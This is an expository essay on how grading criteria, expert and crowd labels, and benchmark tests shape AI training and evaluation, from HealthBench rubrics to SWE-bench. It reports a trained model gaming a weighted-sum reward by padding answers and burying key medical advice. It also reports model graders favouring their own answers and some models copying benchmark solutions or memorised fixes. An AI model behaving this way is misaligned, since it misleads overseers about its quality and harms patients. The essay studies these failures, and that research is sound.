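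These ratings show how good the criteria look, but not how well they pick out good work. Anyone who hadn't noticed that the SQL request was impossible would probably have rated the model's criteria for it as fairly relevant. Ding did test how closely scores based on the templates and on the model's criteria matched people's rankings of agents' work, but left out the experts' criteria. The correlation was .65 for the templates and between .72 and .79 for the model's criteria, depending on how Ding processed the scores.

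*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared a model's criteria with those that physicians had written for HealthBench. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, missed about 56% of the physicians' criteria, and about 56% of the criteria it wrote matched none of the physicians'. These figures depend heavily on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. With a looser threshold, only 9% of the model's criteria went unmatched. The effect on scores is easier to interpret. When a grader marked the same physician-written answers with both sets of criteria, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only .43.

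One of the questions came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit, who asked what to do if there were complications. The physicians' criteria rewarded an answer for telling her to arrange transport with the staff and explaining what to do about heavy bleeding or a prolapsed umbilical cord. They penalised advice to perform manoeuvres that she couldn't perform on herself during labour. The model's criteria also called for an urgent transfer and a list of warning signs, but were much less specific.

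The model also gave some criteria the wrong sign. It gave −5 points to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care" and negative points to four other criteria that describe good behaviour, so an answer would lose points for each mistake it avoided. The ten criteria carry 17 positive points and 17 negative ones, so an answer that met them all would score zero. Reversed signs may explain why the physicians' answers averaged −0.04 under the model's criteria and 0.37 under the physicians' own. One of the pitfalls for the bicarbonate question also had a reversed sign.

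The physicians' list also has problems. One criterion awards 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a slow labour, while another deducts 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

As a remedy, Dhole found the 20 questions most similar to each new one that physicians had already written criteria for, and showed the model those criteria as examples. The share of physicians' criteria that the model missed fell to 41%, and the correlation between scores rose to .55, compared with .47 when the examples were random. Physicians' work on old questions can evidently help a model write criteria for new ones. The new list for the woman in labour was more specific, though it repeated itself and still contained a reversed sign.

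### Training on experts' criteria

Besides identifying the better of two finished answers, criteria used in training have to improve a model's answers. Mehta and colleagues tested this with ComplexConstraints, Surge AI's collection of requests that each contain many requirements, such as a schedule that has to satisfy a dozen people. Experts wrote the requests and 10 to 40 criteria for each. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 of the requests, using the share of criteria it met as the reward.

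On requests held back from training, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about the same as for a model from the same family that had roughly 60 times as many parameters but not this training. The model also improved on two tests from other organisations, from 28.2% to 36.6% on one and from 41.1% to 51.2% on the other. Surge's experts did not help write those tests, so the model must have learned something more general than how to score well with Surge's markers.

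This is good evidence that experts' criteria can train a model well. It doesn't show that they work better than a model's criteria, because Mehta and colleagues didn't train a second model on the same requests with machine-written criteria. They compare their 8.4-point gain on the first outside test with the 6.7 points gained by an earlier project that used synthetic criteria, but that project used a different base model and training method, and they call the comparison "suggestive rather than controlled". The experts had also tuned the difficulty of the requests against leading models, which may account for much of the gain. All the ComplexConstraints figures come from one training run, and Surge sells this kind of data.

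### Higher scores and worse answers

Training on criteria can also make a model worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions with criteria from RubricHub, a large collection generated by language models. The paper evaluates the model on HealthBench in two ways. The usual score uses the detailed criteria for each question. The second uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on for judging whether the answer gets the main decision right, such as by clearly stating that the patient needs emergency care.

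Training raised the usual score from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut the second score from 54.1 to 26.0. Two grader models that were shown the answers without any criteria also chose the untrained model's answer over the trained model's, in about 66% and 94% of pairs. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long text.

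The weighted sum seems to be part of the cause. An answer gets points for every criterion it meets, however easy, so a model can make up for leaving out a decision by adding easy extras. To measure this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more item from the checklist, without explaining it, raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, which is no more than the change from rewording an answer without altering its meaning.

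Dawes got good results from plain sums, but his applicants' grades and test scores were fixed before anyone added them up. Training keeps changing a model's answers in whatever way raises the sum, so the model will learn to meet the easiest criteria.

The study's remedy is to put the criteria into groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets everything in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} c_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

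Here I_k is the set of criteria in group k and w_k is their total weight. As before, cᵢ is 1 if criterion i is met and 0 if it is missed, so a single miss makes the whole product zero.

For the man with the tight chest, one group might contain only the instruction to call emergency services, worth 5 points, and the other might contain the remaining three criteria, worth 5 points together. Reply A, which tells him to call an ambulance, earns the first group's points and scores 0.5. Reply B, which suggests seeing a doctor this week, earns the second group's points and also scores 0.5, although A was narrowly ahead before the criteria were grouped. The study therefore gives each group a failure clause, which names something that cancels that group's points. If the second group's clause is "suggests waiting", B drops to zero. A language model wrote the groups and clauses in the study, but deciding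 which failures should cancel a group's points is a medical judgement that a physician could make.

| Training | Usual score | Physicians' agreed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

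Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. Letting the grader give one overall mark recovered nearly 40%, and Gunjal and colleagues had also found that this worked better than a sum. Length alone was evidently not the problem. But every trained model in the table is still far worse than the untrained one on the physicians' agreed criteria.

The study attributes the remaining loss to the reward still adding the groups' points together. That can't explain all of it, because a version with all the criteria in a single group, where no criterion could make up for another, reached only 36.9. The machine-written criteria probably also contributed. According to the study, Mahmoud and colleagues had seen the same reversal earlier in 2026 and attributed it to criteria that omit important failures. Training on physicians' criteria with the same weighted sum would help to separate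 the two explanations.

A model trained only to copy example answers released with RubricHub scored 66.3 on the physicians' agreed criteria, well above the untrained model. Copying had done worst in Gunjal's experiments, so how well it works may depend heavily on the quality of the examples.

### Criteria from pairs of answers

Whoever writes a list of criteria before training has to guess which faults the model will develop. An alternative is to add criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers. A language model compares two answers to the same question, such as one from the current model and one from an earlier version, and describes the differences that matter. It turns each difference into a criterion, removes duplicates and adds the rest to the list for that question. For the baby with a fever, comparing the 11,000-character reply with an earlier, shorter one could produce the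 criterion that advice on when to seek care should come in the first few sentences. Ding mentions a related system, DR Tulu, in which the criteria for long research reports change along with the model during training.

This method can catch faults that no expert foresaw, but someone still has to judge which answer is better. Lyu and colleagues had physicians choose between the answers before GPT-5.1 drafted criteria to match their choices. If a language model chooses instead, the criteria will reflect that model's preferences.

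Those preferences can be badly wrong. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, removed a section from good published computer science papers and had leading language models write a replacement. Other models preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. When the comparison used criteria that GPT-5.6 had written for it, the replacement won every time.

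### Criteria from published writing

Li and colleagues reversed this result without asking any expert to write criteria. They assumed that the published human version of a section was better than the machine version, and searched for criteria that would score it higher. They started with general instructions on how to write criteria for a missing section. In each round, one model wrote criteria from the instructions, a grader used them to score both versions, and another model revised the instructions after looking at the cases where the machine version won. After a few rounds on eight papers, the researchers tested the criteria on five others. The average score had risen from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fallen from 7.6 to 2.7 for the machine sections.

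The first criteria listed claims and results that a section should contain, so sections that tried to cover the whole paper scored higher. Under the learned criteria, sections score higher when they make a few chosen points and leave the rest to other sections. Experienced authors do this routinely but might not mention it if asked in an interview how they write, much as the trauma surgeons left out most of their decision steps.

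The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter model with the learned criteria as its reward, a method they call RL-XAR. They compared its writing with the untrained model's without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained model's writing for 16 of 18 paper sections and 19 of 20 story continuations. However, the samples are tiny, and the judges had designed the method themselves. On Wikipedia articles, the model's score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where the human article gets 10. GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without this training. Li and colleagues suspect that the grader they used in training was too weak.

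The criteria may also pick up harmless habits that happen to distinguish people from machines. The researchers told the revising model to avoid "superficial tells", and the blind comparisons are some evidence that it did. The experts contribute their writing and the reputation that got it selected. To train the criteria, the researchers chose stories by winners of honours such as the Pulitzer and Nobel prizes, and they chose articles using Wikipedia's own quality ratings. Excellent replies to worried patients would be much harder to find in public.

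### Why physicians' criteria had no advantage in training

Human criteria were 22 to 28 points better than models' on RubricBench, yet Gunjal's model did no better when trained with physicians' criteria than with o3-mini's. One difference is that o3-mini was given a reference answer, while the models in RubricBench were given only the request. A good reference answer to the SQL request would have begun with an explanation that the program can't cover every query, and a model could easily have turned that into a criterion. People supplied the missing knowledge in both studies, by writing criteria for RubricBench and reference answers for Gunjal's study.

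How much detail people supply also seems to matter. Li and colleagues had an AI agent design tests for other agents, including the marking criteria, aiming to make the tests hard but fair. One test was about whether authors' replies to peer reviewers resolve the reviewers' objections. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version made after a researcher described the aim in one sentence, and 65.9 on the version made after a researcher wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material. A reference answer similarly provides much more detail than a request alone.

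Reference answers can't fully explain this, though, because o3-mini's criteria trailed the physicians' by only 2.4 points even when written without a reference answer. The mix of questions probably matters more. Suppose that on misleading pairs, a model's criteria pick the better answer 60% of the time and human criteria do so 83% of the time, roughly as they did for Gemini 3 Pro. Suppose also, as a guess, that both are right on 90% of ordinary pairs and that one pair in ten is misleading. The model's criteria would then be right 87.0% of the time overall and the human criteria 89.3%, so a gap of 23 points on misleading pairs shrinks to about 2. Because training averages over thousands of questions, criteria that are usually right may be good enough.

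An average can also obscure the cases that matter most. Gunjal and colleagues measured success with HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same kind of score rose while the answers got worse. Their grader gave one overall mark, which should have reduced this problem, but a model that learned to bury the main advice could still have done well on their test. Testing on the criteria that physicians agreed on, or on questions that themselves contain an error, might have shown a difference between the two models.

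## Physicians who grade the same answer differently

Physicians who agree on a criterion can still disagree about whether an answer meets it. For HealthBench, OpenAI had physicians judge model answers against 34 criteria that groups of physicians had agreed on. Each case was one answer to one conversation, judged on one criterion, nearly always by two physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

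### Dividing up the variation

Variance decomposition estimates how much of the variation in a set of verdicts goes with each of several sources. Count "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. The physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so the variance of the verdicts is about 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.18. Borgohain and Mariathas modelled each verdict as a sum,

$$y = \mu + p_i + c_j + e$$

where μ is the average, pᵢ is how lenient physician i is, cⱼ is how easy criterion j is to meet, and e is whatever is left over. The variances of the last three terms add up to the total.

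| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Neither | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

A variance of 0.0043 means a standard deviation of about 0.066, so a fairly strict physician would tick around 69% of the boxes and a fairly lenient one around 82%. That difference is small compared with the others. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of the seven physicians whose marking was most unusual, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

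Some of the 81.8% reflects agreement between physicians. The formula has no term for the individual case, so if both physicians say that one answer meets a criterion and both say that another doesn't, the difference between the answers goes into e. The rate of disagreement gives a rough idea of how much. Two verdicts on the same case have a variance of 0.5 if they differ and 0 if they match. Pairs of physicians differ about 22% of the time, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11, or roughly 60% of the total. At least 20 of the 81.8 points must therefore come from differences between answers on which the physicians agreed.

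The rest mixes two kinds of disagreement. A physician may be consistently strict about certain cases, such as any answer that names a drug without its side effects, or may grade the same answer differently on another day. Separating the two would require showing the same physician the same case twice, which nobody did. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who looked again at biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time, so chance could explain a large part of this disagreement.

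The 2.4% share for general leniency also understates how much the choice of physician matters. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for each physician's marking of each criterion, it accounted for about half of the variation previously attributed to the criterion. This suggests that roughly 8% of the total variation comes from physicians reading the same criterion differently.

### Missing context

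Separate panels of physicians had tagged some of the HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Some uncertainty can be removed with more information, as when a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight. Other uncertainty would remain even then, because the medical evidence itself is unclear. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often the graders disagreed on each kind.

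| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording raised the probability that physicians would disagree on a grade from 13.2% to 28.0%, increasing the odds by a factor of about 2.55. Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, perhaps because physicians agree that an answer should state the uncertainty.

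This suggests that a developer who wants more consistent grades should improve the cases before looking for better graders. If clearer questions brought the 28.0% down to 13.2%, the overall rate of disagreement across the tagged cases would fall by nearly a third, from 19.2% to 13.3%. Borgohain and Mariathas play down the possible gain because the tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians split. But that statistic measures how well the tags predict individual splits, and a developer probably cares more about the overall rate.

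It is uncertain whether clearer questions would reduce disagreement, because nobody tested rewritten questions and different criteria apply to different conversations. Among the seven groups of cases in HealthBench, physicians disagreed most on those about seeking context (30.0%) and least on those about hedging (19.2%). So they may have been disagreeing about when an answer should ask for more information. Adding the child's weight to a question about a dose would remove that dispute from the test, but real parents will still leave it out. A criterion for what a good answer does when the weight is missing would be more useful, and writing one takes someone who knows that the dose depends on weight.

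### How much the grader matters

The HealthBench data can't show that graders are interchangeable. All 186 graders were physicians, so we can't infer from the data how a nurse, a layperson or another model would have marked the same answers. Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether physicians disagreed less within their own specialty and found no effect, but they had to guess each physician's specialty. They used a language model to sort the conversations by specialty, then assigned each physician the most common specialty among their cases. That specialty made up only about 42% of a physician's cases on average, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

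Psychiatrists who rated answers on broader scales differed much more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health, scoring each from 1 to 5 on eight qualities after a 90-minute joint practice session. Reliability, measured as the share of the variation in ratings that reflected differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The researchers treat anything under 0.40 as poor.

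The psychiatrists differed most on whether a reply was clear about its limits as an AI system. One gave 92% of the replies a 2 for this. Of the 170 replies that a more lenient colleague gave a 4, the strict psychiatrist gave 163 a 2. In an interview, the strict psychiatrist said that to earn a high grade, a reply had to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

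Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different approaches, so three others might have agreed more. Still, these two were clearly applying different standards, and averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3 that reflects neither standard. A yes-or-no criterion such as "reminds the user that it is an AI" would probably make their marks agree immediately. They would still disagree about whether to require the reminder, but they would argue about it once, while writing the criteria, instead of 360 times while marking. HealthBench's physicians may have differed so little in leniency partly because other physicians had already settled the criteria.

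### Random and systematic error

Whether it helps to hire more graders depends on the kind of mistakes they make. Random errors differ from one grader to the next and tend to cancel out. Systematic errors push every grader in the same direction. If n graders share a lean of b, and each also makes independent random errors with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

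Suppose graders score replies from 1 to 5, score them half a point too high on average, and make random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Graders | Squared error, no lean | Squared error, lean of half a point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The average of four graders without the shared bias is slightly more accurate than the average of a hundred with it. Training on many examples has a similar effect to averaging many graders, because random errors in the labels partly cancel out while the model learns the systematic errors. More billing data therefore could not have fixed the algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for medical need.

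People can make systematic errors on very simple tasks. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) asked students to label what German restaurant reviews said about food, service, atmosphere and price. Two students misunderstood the instructions and marked "neutral" for every topic a sentence didn't mention, instead of leaving it blank. Three students labelled each sentence and the majority decided, so if these two had worked on the same sentences, they would have outvoted the third every time.

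### Cheap labels for everyday judgements

In the best-known case for replacing experts with crowds, *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to do five language tasks that experts had already done. In one, ten workers rated how much anger, fear, joy and other feelings each of 100 headlines expressed. A single worker agreed with the experts less than another expert did (average correlations of .42 and .58). But the average of four workers' ratings typically agreed with the experts as well as one expert's ratings did, and all 7,000 ratings cost $2.

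The number of workers needed to match an expert varied a lot by emotion. Two were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but ten were too few for fear. In another task, workers had to say whether "president" meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The majority answer differed from the expert label in one of 177 examples. There, the expert label wrongly identified the Egyptian president, who was visiting Libya, as the head of a company.

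Experts weren't worth their price as labellers for tasks like these. Any fluent reader knows enough to do them, so most of the workers' errors probably came from carelessness, and averaging their labels removes such errors.

### Retinal images

Doctors check for diabetic retinopathy, a common cause of blindness, by looking for tiny bulges and bleeds in photographs of the retina. For *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, mostly at Google, had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs separately. The specialists then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus, a process called adjudication. The table shows how many of the cases judged moderate or worse in the final consensus each method had caught.

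| Graders | Individually | By majority |
|---|---|---|
| Three general ophthalmologists | 75–76% | 83.8% |
| Three retina specialists | 74–82% | 88.1% |

The specialists' majority vote missed 25 of 210 diseased retinas, which they recognised only after discussion. Three graders with the same individual detection rates and fully independent errors would catch about 87% by majority vote, so the specialists' 88% is about what averaging can be expected to achieve. Their lead over the ophthalmologists is less certain, because both groups were scored against the specialists' own consensus.

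Discussion also exposed systematic errors. One source was dust on the camera lens, which leaves the same spot on photograph after photograph and can look like a small bulge in a blood vessel. When judging whether swelling needed a referral, some specialists had also been using a distance of two disc diameters from the centre of the retina instead of the correct distance of one. Discussion was enough to correct this mistake, whereas adding graders with the same habit would have repeated it.

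Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time, so Krause and colleagues used it sparingly. They trained their model on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades. They used adjudicated grades for another 3,737 photographs, or 0.22% of the development data, to help choose settings such as image resolution. The finished model was about as accurate as individual specialists.

Careful labels also made it easier to see which changes worked. When the researchers raised the resolution, the model's AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose by less than 0.01 measured against the majority grades, but from 0.952 to 0.984 measured against the adjudicated grades. A team with only the majority grades might have decided that higher resolution wasn't worth the extra computation.

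Krause and colleagues credit the adjudicated grades with much of the model's improvement over an earlier version, but the new model also had more training data and a newer design. They didn't build the same model without the adjudicated grades, so the size of the grades' contribution is unknown. A few thousand adjudicated grades for tuning and testing still look like a good use of specialists' time. Adjudicating all 1.6 million training images would have taken them far longer, and the result suggests it wasn't necessary.

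### Emotional support

Studies of emotional support have compared specialists, laypeople and language models as graders of the same material. They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts, a group of crowdworkers and the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. They rated each conversation on 21 measures, such as whether the helper dismissed the other person's feelings.

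In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit. With a clinical psychologist, they defined three behaviours: comforting the person, offering another way of seeing the situation, and endorsing the person's own view of what happened and who is to blame. Two clinically trained raters, 94 members of the public and two language models then looked for these behaviours in the replies. The table gives the median across Kumar's measures and, for Chi's three behaviours, the results for Claude Sonnet 5.

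| What they judged | Specialist with specialist | Specialists with laypeople | Specialists with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic communication | .58 | .33 | .60 |
| Comfort | .80 | .53 | .72 |
| Another perspective | .69 | .51 | .65 |
| Endorsement | .40 | .41 | .65 |

Averaging partly explains why the models seem to match or beat the specialists in two rows. The first column compares individual specialists, while the others use the specialists' median or mean, which contains less random error. The models' advantage over laypeople is more convincing, since both were measured against the same standard.

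The laypeople's errors were partly systematic. Kumar's crowdworkers gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 measures. In Chi's study, most of the lay raters missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had found. They also rated replies written in the style of a friend about as helpful as those in the style of a therapist (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although the friend-style replies contained more endorsement and offered fewer new perspectives. Training a model on such ratings would do little to reduce how often it tells angry people that they are right.

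Thirty instances is a small sample, and the trained raters often disagreed about endorsement. Endorsement is also sometimes appropriate, since some complaints of unfair treatment are justified. But for this task, it seems worth paying specialists to define what to look for and to check a sample. A model can then label the thousands of remaining replies about as well as the specialists would.

### Summaries and pronouns

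The choice of human graders can determine how good a model looks. For summaries of news articles, *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which the average scores of experts and crowdworkers were almost uncorrelated. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) finds that two models agreed with experts more than with crowdworkers on every quality except fluency. On whether a summary was consistent with its source, the model Gemma 3 had an agreement of 0.65 with the experts and −0.35 with the crowdworkers, on a scale where 0 is chance. The crowdworkers' most common score was 4 for every quality, so many of them may not have been judging the qualities separately.

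Developers also need to check that the people they hire have the expertise they claim. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who said they were experts in English got 68.5% right, and those who didn't got 69.0%. Local students with a background in the subject got 80.8%, although English wasn't their first language. The study suggests that the recruiting website didn't make clear what kind of expertise it meant.

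### Models that mark medical answers

A good model given a reference answer can mark short medical answers almost as consistently as a physician. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine models judged whether answers to German exam-style questions were correct. On 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, a physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine averaged 0.709. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an agreement of 0.694 with the majority of all ten.

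The models' remaining errors were harder to remove by averaging. Philipp and colleagues tried every possible panel of three, five or seven models from a pool of seven, and the best panel of five scored 0.695, almost exactly the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone. Weaker models may have lowered the panel's score, but shared mistakes would have the same effect. Four of the five models that had also written answers graded their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more generously than models from other families did. A developer who uses one model both to write and to grade answers would build this bias into the reward.

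Physicians were also more willing than Gemini 3 Flash to admit that they couldn't judge an answer. The typical physician declined to mark 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash never declined. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts and a model had a similar level of agreement, 0.649. The experts tended to focus on clinically important errors, while the model relied more on how closely the wording matched the reference answer.

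So physicians need to supply the reference answers, and probably to review the hard cases, which the model won't identify, but they don't need to mark every short exam answer.

### Training on labels from models

An expert's agreement with a label does not determine how useful the label is for training. The most direct test is to train the same kind of model on labels from each source and compare the models. Results so far vary by task.

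*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) compared human and machine labels for training a search model used to check company reports against accounting rules. One version learned from 1,616 examples labelled by people, and another from 4,930 examples on which three language models had agreed. On rules that hadn't appeared in training, the version trained on machine labels found 40% of the right passages and the version trained on human labels found 36%. On familiar rules, the version trained on human labels did slightly better. The margins of error overlapped in both cases, which suggests that having three times as many labels, all of them free, made up for whatever errors the machine labels contained.

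*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) reports a larger advantage for machine labels in detecting patterns of distorted thinking, such as assuming the worst, on which human experts often disagree. In one set-up, a model trained on a language model's labels improved on its baseline by 33.1%, compared with 16.1% for one trained on the original human labels. The paper attributes the difference to the machine labels' consistency. That is plausible, but consistent labels are easier to imitate whether or not they are right, so the result doesn't show that the trained model identifies distorted thinking more accurately.

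Machine labels did not do nearly as well on medical scans. In *Taurus* (2026), models that outline parts of the body on CT scans performed much worse when trained on labels from the basic automatic system than when trained on human labels. In one collection, 13 of the 78 training labels had the wrong orientation, and the system's review step could not correct them. The paper also describes more accurate versions of the labelling system, but no models had yet been trained on their output. For now, people who can outline an aneurysm correctly seem well worth their cost. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) recommends checking for every new task whether a model does better than non-experts with some training. Most of these comparisons left out that cheaper alternative.

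## Software that passes tests and software a maintainer would accept

Anyone can run a program to see whether it works, but nobody can do this with a medical answer, which is partly why physicians disagree about them. Most large software projects have hundreds of automatic tests that run the code, but these only show whether it does what the tests check. A maintainer, one of the developers who decide which changes go into a shared project, may refuse a change that works because they also have to read and repair the code for years afterwards.

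### How SWE-bench Verified scores a model

SWE-bench is a set of problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as a GitHub issue, a bug report or request that a developer later resolved. A model gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that decide the score. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the model has fixed the issue. The second set passes on the old code and is run again to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and it gets credit for the problem only if its code passes all of them.

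Developers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, not expecting anyone to use them as a benchmark. Many were unsuitable for that purpose, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of the problems for vague descriptions and unfair tests. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 developers took part, with three checking each problem. The benchmark became a standard measure of coding ability, and by February 2026 the best model scored 80.9%.

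### Changes that maintainers refused

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, has twice compared test scores with a human review of the same code. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects. It passed the tests 38% of the time, but METR's researchers read 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge into the project.

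That result is weaker than it sounds, because only four of the 15 changes had passed the tests and none of the reviewers maintained either project. Those four all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one had a fault in its main function that the project's tests had missed. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each change, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on these issues.

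In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, without being told which changes were human-written.

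The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, has an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have refused about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted maintainer scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

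Maintainers rejected some changes over code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others for more serious problems that the tests should have caught: the change broke something else or didn't fix the issue. Claude 4 Opus passed maintainers' review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models.

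The models had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the faults. On the other hand, the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which all four passing changes in the earlier study would have needed. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so maintainers might refuse a quite different proportion of changes from today's models.

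The adjustment is also imprecise because it depends on only 47 human changes. The 95% confidence interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so an acceptance rate of 34% could be adjusted to anything from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI found that 59.4% of the 138 problems had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

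The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. One issue requested support for Python's type hints in a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct solution without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the model hadn't been asked to do. For example, one developer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once. The benchmark described only one of the bugs but tested for all three fixes.

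The 59.4% rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model often failed them. The 82 flawed problems it found make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 it didn't audit may include more. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had estimated that 5–10% of the problems were flawed. If nobody could solve the 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

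METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongly rejected changes. They reviewed some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a change for only one issue. Chance may explain part of the difference, because METR's sample was small and not random. The two groups also applied different standards. OpenAI's engineers assessed whether the tests could reject working code, which a maintainer might still refuse for its style.

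OpenAI's other complaint was that models had seen the answers. The projects and their fixes are public, and companies train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the problems, and all three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the exact fix when given only a problem's identifier. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had added it.

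Faulty tests and leaked answers make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix has also memorized the arbitrary names that the tests require. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

OpenAI has since retracted that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

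### Wrong answers in an expert-written exam

The tests in SWE-bench originally had another purpose, but specialists also make mistakes when they write an exam specifically for AI models. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, has 2,500 questions by academics and other specialists in dozens of subjects. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for science, estimated that 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists had made only a few atoms of this element, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and it may not be a gas.

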